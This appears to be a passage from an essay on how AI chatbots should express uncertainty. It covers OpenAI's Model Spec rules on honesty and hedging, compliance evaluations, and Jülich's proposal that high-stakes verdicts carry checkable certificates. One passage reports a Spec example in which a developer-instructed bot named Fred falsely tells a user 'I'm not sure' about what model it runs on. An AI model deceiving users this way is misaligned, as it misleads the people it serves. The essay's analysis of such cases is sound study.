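If "perhaps" conveys only a possibility, 1874 should get about 33 points, as it would with no remark, but people should object to the colleague more often. If "perhaps" conveys a lean, 1874 should get more points. The second remark tests where a lean comes from. If the extra points disappear but the objections remain, readers were inferring the lean from the chatbot's choice of which date to mention, which is consistent with the theory of weak assertion. If the extra points remain, or people find the remark contradictory, the lean is probably part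 of what "perhaps" means.

The 45% is a placeholder. A pilot study would measure how many points readers give 1874 after reading "perhaps", and that number would replace the 45% in the third remark. The two remarks would then leave readers equally confident in the date, so any extra objections to "perhaps" would come from the wording. The experiment would need around 700 people for each remark to detect differences as small as those Warren and colleagues found between formats, about 0.15 standard deviations.

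## Rules for deployed models, and how they are followed

Developers have to tell their models how to answer unsettled questions without waiting for experiments on how readers interpret each wording. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, a document of rules and sample answers that it has updated at least four times since September 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI adds that the Spec is partly a target, so its models may not yet follow every rule in it.

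### Doubt about facts and silence on contested questions

The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) asks models, under the heading "Do not lie", to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and not to mislead users by deliberately leaving out something that would change their understanding. A model that gives 1874 as the opening date in only six conversations out of ten could arguably break this rule by answering "It opened in 1874" without qualification, even if the date is right. The rule doesn't prescribe any particular wording, so "I think", "60%" and "I don't know" could all satisfy it.

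The Spec's rule "Express uncertainty" had less authority in an earlier edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels of authority run from root, which nothing in a conversation can override, through system, developer and user down to guideline. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 edition, with "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. The advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions was also a guideline.

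A developer can override even the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In one of the Spec's examples, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and wants to keep this secret. It instructs Fred to say that it doesn't know, or to deflect, if anyone asks. When a user does, OpenAI approves the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." This goes further than van Elswyk's strategic hedging, in which a speaker signals a weaker position than they have. Fred's instructions include what it is built on, so "I'm not sure" is false, and the user can't distinguish it from real doubt. OpenAI leaves responsibility for this with the developer, noting that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies.

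On moral and political questions, the Spec asks for reticence whether or not the model is unsure. If a user asks whether the wealthy should pay higher taxes, the model should by default set out the main arguments on each side without choosing between them. The Spec's sample answer says that opponents "suggest" that higher taxes "could" discourage investment. Whether higher taxes do discourage investment is partly a factual question, and a model might have good evidence about it. But the hedged wording could stay the same whatever the evidence showed, because it also keeps the model neutral. A user therefore can't tell from the wording whether economists are divided, the model is unsure, or the model is only being even-handed.

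Two approved answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" fail to convey how well the evidence supports any particular claim about affirmative action. In one, the model says that it has no opinions on the subject. In the other, it says "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and summarises the debate. However, under the Spec, models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence, which would help readers who noticed the proportions.

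The Spec discourages qualifications where there is no moral ambiguity and no reasonable opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!", and calling the question complex counts as a violation.

In March 2026 OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which it says reflected user feedback. The announcement includes no figures on how often the model hedged before and after the update, or on whether the caveats it dropped had been attached to doubtful answers. User feedback is a risky guide here, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

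The August 2026 edition of the Spec has a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. Premises matter because they can enter the common ground without anyone asserting them. If a user asks "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1874?" and the model just names an engineer, the date becomes part of the common ground.

### What a compliance score can measure

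Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses. For each conversation, the model wrote a reply, and GPT-5 Thinking graded it from 1 to 7 using the Spec and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case. The grader scored each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

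| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such questions come up. Older models are also at a disadvantage because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained them. GPT-5 Thinking, which graded the answers, also got the highest score, and I think this might reflect some bias toward answers like its own.

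These scores can't show how well the models express uncertainty. There are fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and the announcement breaks the results down only by the Spec's main sections. More conversations would help, but the grader still couldn't check whether a hedge matches the model's confidence. If a model writes "I think it opened in 1874", the grader can't tell whether the model would give that date in six conversations out of ten or in all of them, and would approve a sensible-looking hedge either way. The independent tests of hedging avoid this by asking the same question repeatedly. Similarly, a grader who sees one neutral answer about taxes can't tell whether the model is unsure or withholding an opinion.

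A developer could combine the two methods to measure whether a model follows the rule on candour. It would ask each question many times and separate the factual questions from the contested ones. For the factual questions, it would check whether the model hedges more when its answers vary than when they stay the same. For the contested questions, it could ask separately about the factual claims involved, such as the effect of a tax on investment, and check whether the model is more definite about claims with better support.

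### No certificate, no verdict

OpenAI's rules rely on the model to judge how sure it is. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that this is not good enough when an answer could affect someone's health, liberty or legal status, or public debate. In such cases, he would let a system assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise, the system must answer "Undetermined".

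The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that one may assert that a number with some property exists only if one can produce the number or a method for finding it. He also refused to assert "either p or not p" without a way of establishing one side. Nobody has proved, for example, that the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π, or that it doesn't. Most mathematicians would still say that one or the other must be true, but Brouwer thought that this treats an open problem as though someone had already solved it. Jülich borrows Brouwer's standard for asserting without his view of truth. The three statuses describe what a system is entitled to say:

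- Licensed assertion: the system has an adequate certificate for the claim and none against it.
- Licensed denial: it has an adequate certificate against the claim and none for it.
- Undetermined: it has neither, or it has both.

A denial needs its own certificate, so failing to find evidence for a claim is never enough to justify denying it. Suppose a court case over who must repair a bridge depends on whether the bridge opened in 1874. An authenticated opening notice could justify asserting that it did, and a photograph of traffic on the bridge, reliably dated to 1860, could justify denying it. Ten identical answers from a language model would not justify either the assertion or the denial.

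High accuracy isn't enough either, because a 99% accuracy rate describes a class of answers and gives someone who doubts a particular answer nothing specific to examine. Jülich allows measures of uncertainty to form part of a certificate but not to replace it. He also rejects hedging as a solution, because people can take "It is likely that the minister is corrupt" as a verdict. Van Elswyk's positional norm, by contrast, allows a speaker who finds the claim probable to say so.

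People don't usually have to give their grounds before they make a claim. Jülich treats machines more strictly because a journalist can be made to correct an error, whereas a machine's verdict may have nobody clearly responsible for it and may reach many people who never question it. He cites an experiment in which features such as cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. His argument applies whether or not models can assert things, since an organisation may adopt a model's verdict as its own.

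Q. Wu makes a milder proposal in *From capability to assertability* (2026). As Jülich describes it, Wu wants people to evaluate what a model can do and also how it presents a claim, including whether the evidence is admissible for the purpose. Wu would let the model qualify a claim that has limited support, and would leave the exact standards to the people and practices concerned. So Wu might accept "The surviving records suggest 1874, but nobody has found the opening notice" where Jülich would require "Undetermined" for the date itself.

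### The secretary and the oil leases

Jülich's main example is fictional. A cabinet secretary called Brat Fable has leased public oil reserves on generous terms, and there are rumours that oil executives gave him money. A citizen asks a chatbot called Tooth Social whether he behaved corruptly. Under a standard that an institution has published in advance, "serious corruption" requires every condition in this table:

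| Condition | When the story breaks | After a congressional report |
|---|---|---|
| He held the office | Established | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| He received the benefit | Records incomplete | Established by subpoenaed records |
| The terms were below market value | Not enough evidence | Established by valuations |
| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000 | Between $760,000 and $840,000 |
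| He gave the terms in exchange for the benefit | No official finding | Established by the committee's finding |
| Status of the whole claim | Undetermined | Licensed assertion |

At first, Tooth Social says it isn't entitled to assert or deny that the secretary was corrupt, and lists the conditions that remain open. After the report, it asserts the claim and attaches the certificate. The citizen accepts that the payments were made for the leases but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. If Tooth Social had said only that it was 83% confident of corruption, the citizen wouldn't have known there was a threshold to question.

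Denying the allegation is much harder than establishing it. To establish it, the system needs one payment and one lease that meet all the conditions. Even if investigators clear the secretary of every alleged payment, there could be another that nobody has found, so an open-ended allegation of corruption might stay undetermined forever. Jülich recognises that this is unfair to an innocent person, since a permanent "Undetermined" looks suspicious. He proposes that systems also rule on allegations about a particular payment and lease, which fail if any one condition is not met.

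### Why a certified answer to everything is a strong promise

Suppose that a company promises a certified yes or no for every question within its system's stated scope. Jülich shows that it has then promised a decision procedure, a method that settles every such question in a finite number of steps. The proof turns the system itself into the method:

1. Take any question within the scope and run the system on it.
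2. By the first half of the promise, the system stops and answers yes or no.
3. By the second half, its records contain an adequate certificate for that answer.
4. The records are finite and there is a mechanical way to check each certificate, so search them until an adequate one turns up.
5. Return the answer with its certificate.

The argument also requires that a certificate for "no" refute the claim, not merely record that the system found no support for it. If no decision procedure is possible with the available evidence and computing time, the company can't keep its promise.

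Numerical thresholds give the clearest example. Suppose a system must determine whether a score is at least 0.5 and can calculate the score only to within a margin of error. If the calculated range is 0.51 to 0.53, the answer is yes. If it is 0.48 to 0.53, the system can't certify either answer yet. More computation will narrow the range, but if the score is exactly 0.5, the range may always extend slightly below 0.5, so the system may never be able to certify that the answer is yes.

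The proof is short because it follows mostly from the definitions, and Jülich says it matters because of the choices it forces. A developer whose system can't settle every case has to issue some verdicts without certificates, treat a lack of proof as a denial, remove the hard cases from the scope, or allow a third answer. I think this is a useful way to examine a product that always answers yes or no. But the argument doesn't show that any particular subject lacks a decision procedure. For example, if a county holds an authenticated opening record for each of its bridges, a lookup will certify every answer.

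The corruption case doesn't illustrate the proof either, as Jülich acknowledges. A committee's finding can justify a public statement and later turn out to be wrong, so it doesn't prove the claim in the sense the argument requires. The case for "Undetermined" in politics rests on his view of what citizens are owed.

### "Undetermined", "perhaps" and 50%

"Undetermined" could look like a formal way of saying "Perhaps he did, perhaps he didn't", or of giving the claim a probability of 50%. The three answers commit the speaker to different things:

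| | "Undetermined" | "Perhaps he did, perhaps he didn't" | "I am 50% confident that he did" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker does | States that the certificates don't license exactly one answer | Keeps both answers out of the common ground | Reports a credence of 0.5 |
| Could a speaker who is 90% confident say it properly? | Yes | Yes, on Incurvati and Schlöder's theory | No |
| Someone replies "He did. I saw him take the money." | No conflict | The speaker has to object or withdraw "perhaps he didn't" | No conflict |
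| Can one say the same of 1784, 1847 and 1874 as opening dates? | Yes | Yes, with "perhaps" for each | No, since the total would be 150% |

The third row shows why "Undetermined" is a strong assertion about the system's certificates rather than a pair of weak assertions. A witness can accept it and still insist that the secretary took the money. To also stop people from treating the secretary's guilt or innocence as agreed, the system would have to add "perhaps he did, perhaps he didn't", or something with the same effect.

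When Jülich's system answers "undetermined", it must also report whether eligible evidence is missing, the certificates conflict, a certificate fails one of the requirements, the system's calculations are too imprecise, or it has run out of time or computing power. For the bridge, an unsearched archive would count as missing evidence, and an opening notice and an official register with different dates would be a conflict. If the user hasn't said whether they mean the opening to carts or to trains, the claim to check is unclear, which counts as a failed requirement. Allen and colleagues tried to separate missing evidence from conflict by asking a model two questions, with doubtful results. A system that has to cite documents has a better chance of separating them, and people can check whether it did.

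One advantage of a probability is that people can calculate with it. An editor who knows the cost of reprinting a leaflet can use a calibrated 50% to decide whether to pay for an archive search. The editor can learn from "undetermined" what to look for, but not whether the search is worth the money.

### Cost, unhelpfulness and who sets the standard

Checking certificates takes time and money, and a system has to identify a claim before it can check it. A chatbot's answer about an oil scandal may contain dozens of claims, some of them only implied. Jülich doesn't claim to have solved this, and suggests that early systems use templates that fix the claim in advance. That would suit a benefits office better than a general chatbot. It would also leave a loophole, because a chatbot could describe the secretary's new yacht at length without saying that he took a bribe, and the rule would cover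 that insinuation only if the system recognised it as a claim.

The rule may also stop the system from telling people things they would want to know. Suppose bank records prove that somebody in the department took a payment, but not who. Most people would be willing to assert that somebody did. Jülich's rule, read strictly, requires the system to identify the recipient before asserting this, just as Brouwer required the number.

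Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was right 75% of the time and declined to answer when its confidence was low. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it would still have withheld about 28%. They say that developers are often unwilling to accept this loss. The figures don't apply directly to Jülich's system, which declines when it lacks a certificate, not when it lacks confidence. But that system could easily withhold more, because a model may get thousands of facts right without being able to cite an authenticated record for any of them.

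Jülich limits the loss by applying the rule only to high-stakes questions and by letting the system report, with certificates, whatever parts of the answer it can establish. But if a benefits office must decide a claim by Friday and the system returns "Undetermined" on Thursday, the office still needs a separate rule about whether to pay, wait or call in a person. The delays may also fall mostly on people with poor records, such as those often missing from official data. Jülich would have institutions track how often different groups receive "Undetermined".

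But a falling rate isn't always an improvement. One institution might lower its rate by finding better records, and another by declaring all cases that require a congressional finding outside its system's scope. An auditor would have to check the scope and the standards as well as the rate.

The hardest objection is about who sets those standards. No calculation can show that a bribe becomes serious at $500,000. Jülich leaves the threshold to legal and democratic institutions, and Wu leaves standards to the relevant people and practices. OpenAI writes the Model Spec itself, though it says its September 2025 edition drew on public input. Publishing a threshold makes it easier to criticise but doesn't make it fair, and certificates can lend authority to a dishonest institution. If the secretary's allies controlled the committee, its report could still meet the published standard for evidence,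 and Tooth Social would repeat its conclusion with a certificate attached. A citizen could see which finding the system relied on and challenge it, but Jülich concedes that this takes the same skills he fears confident machines will erode.
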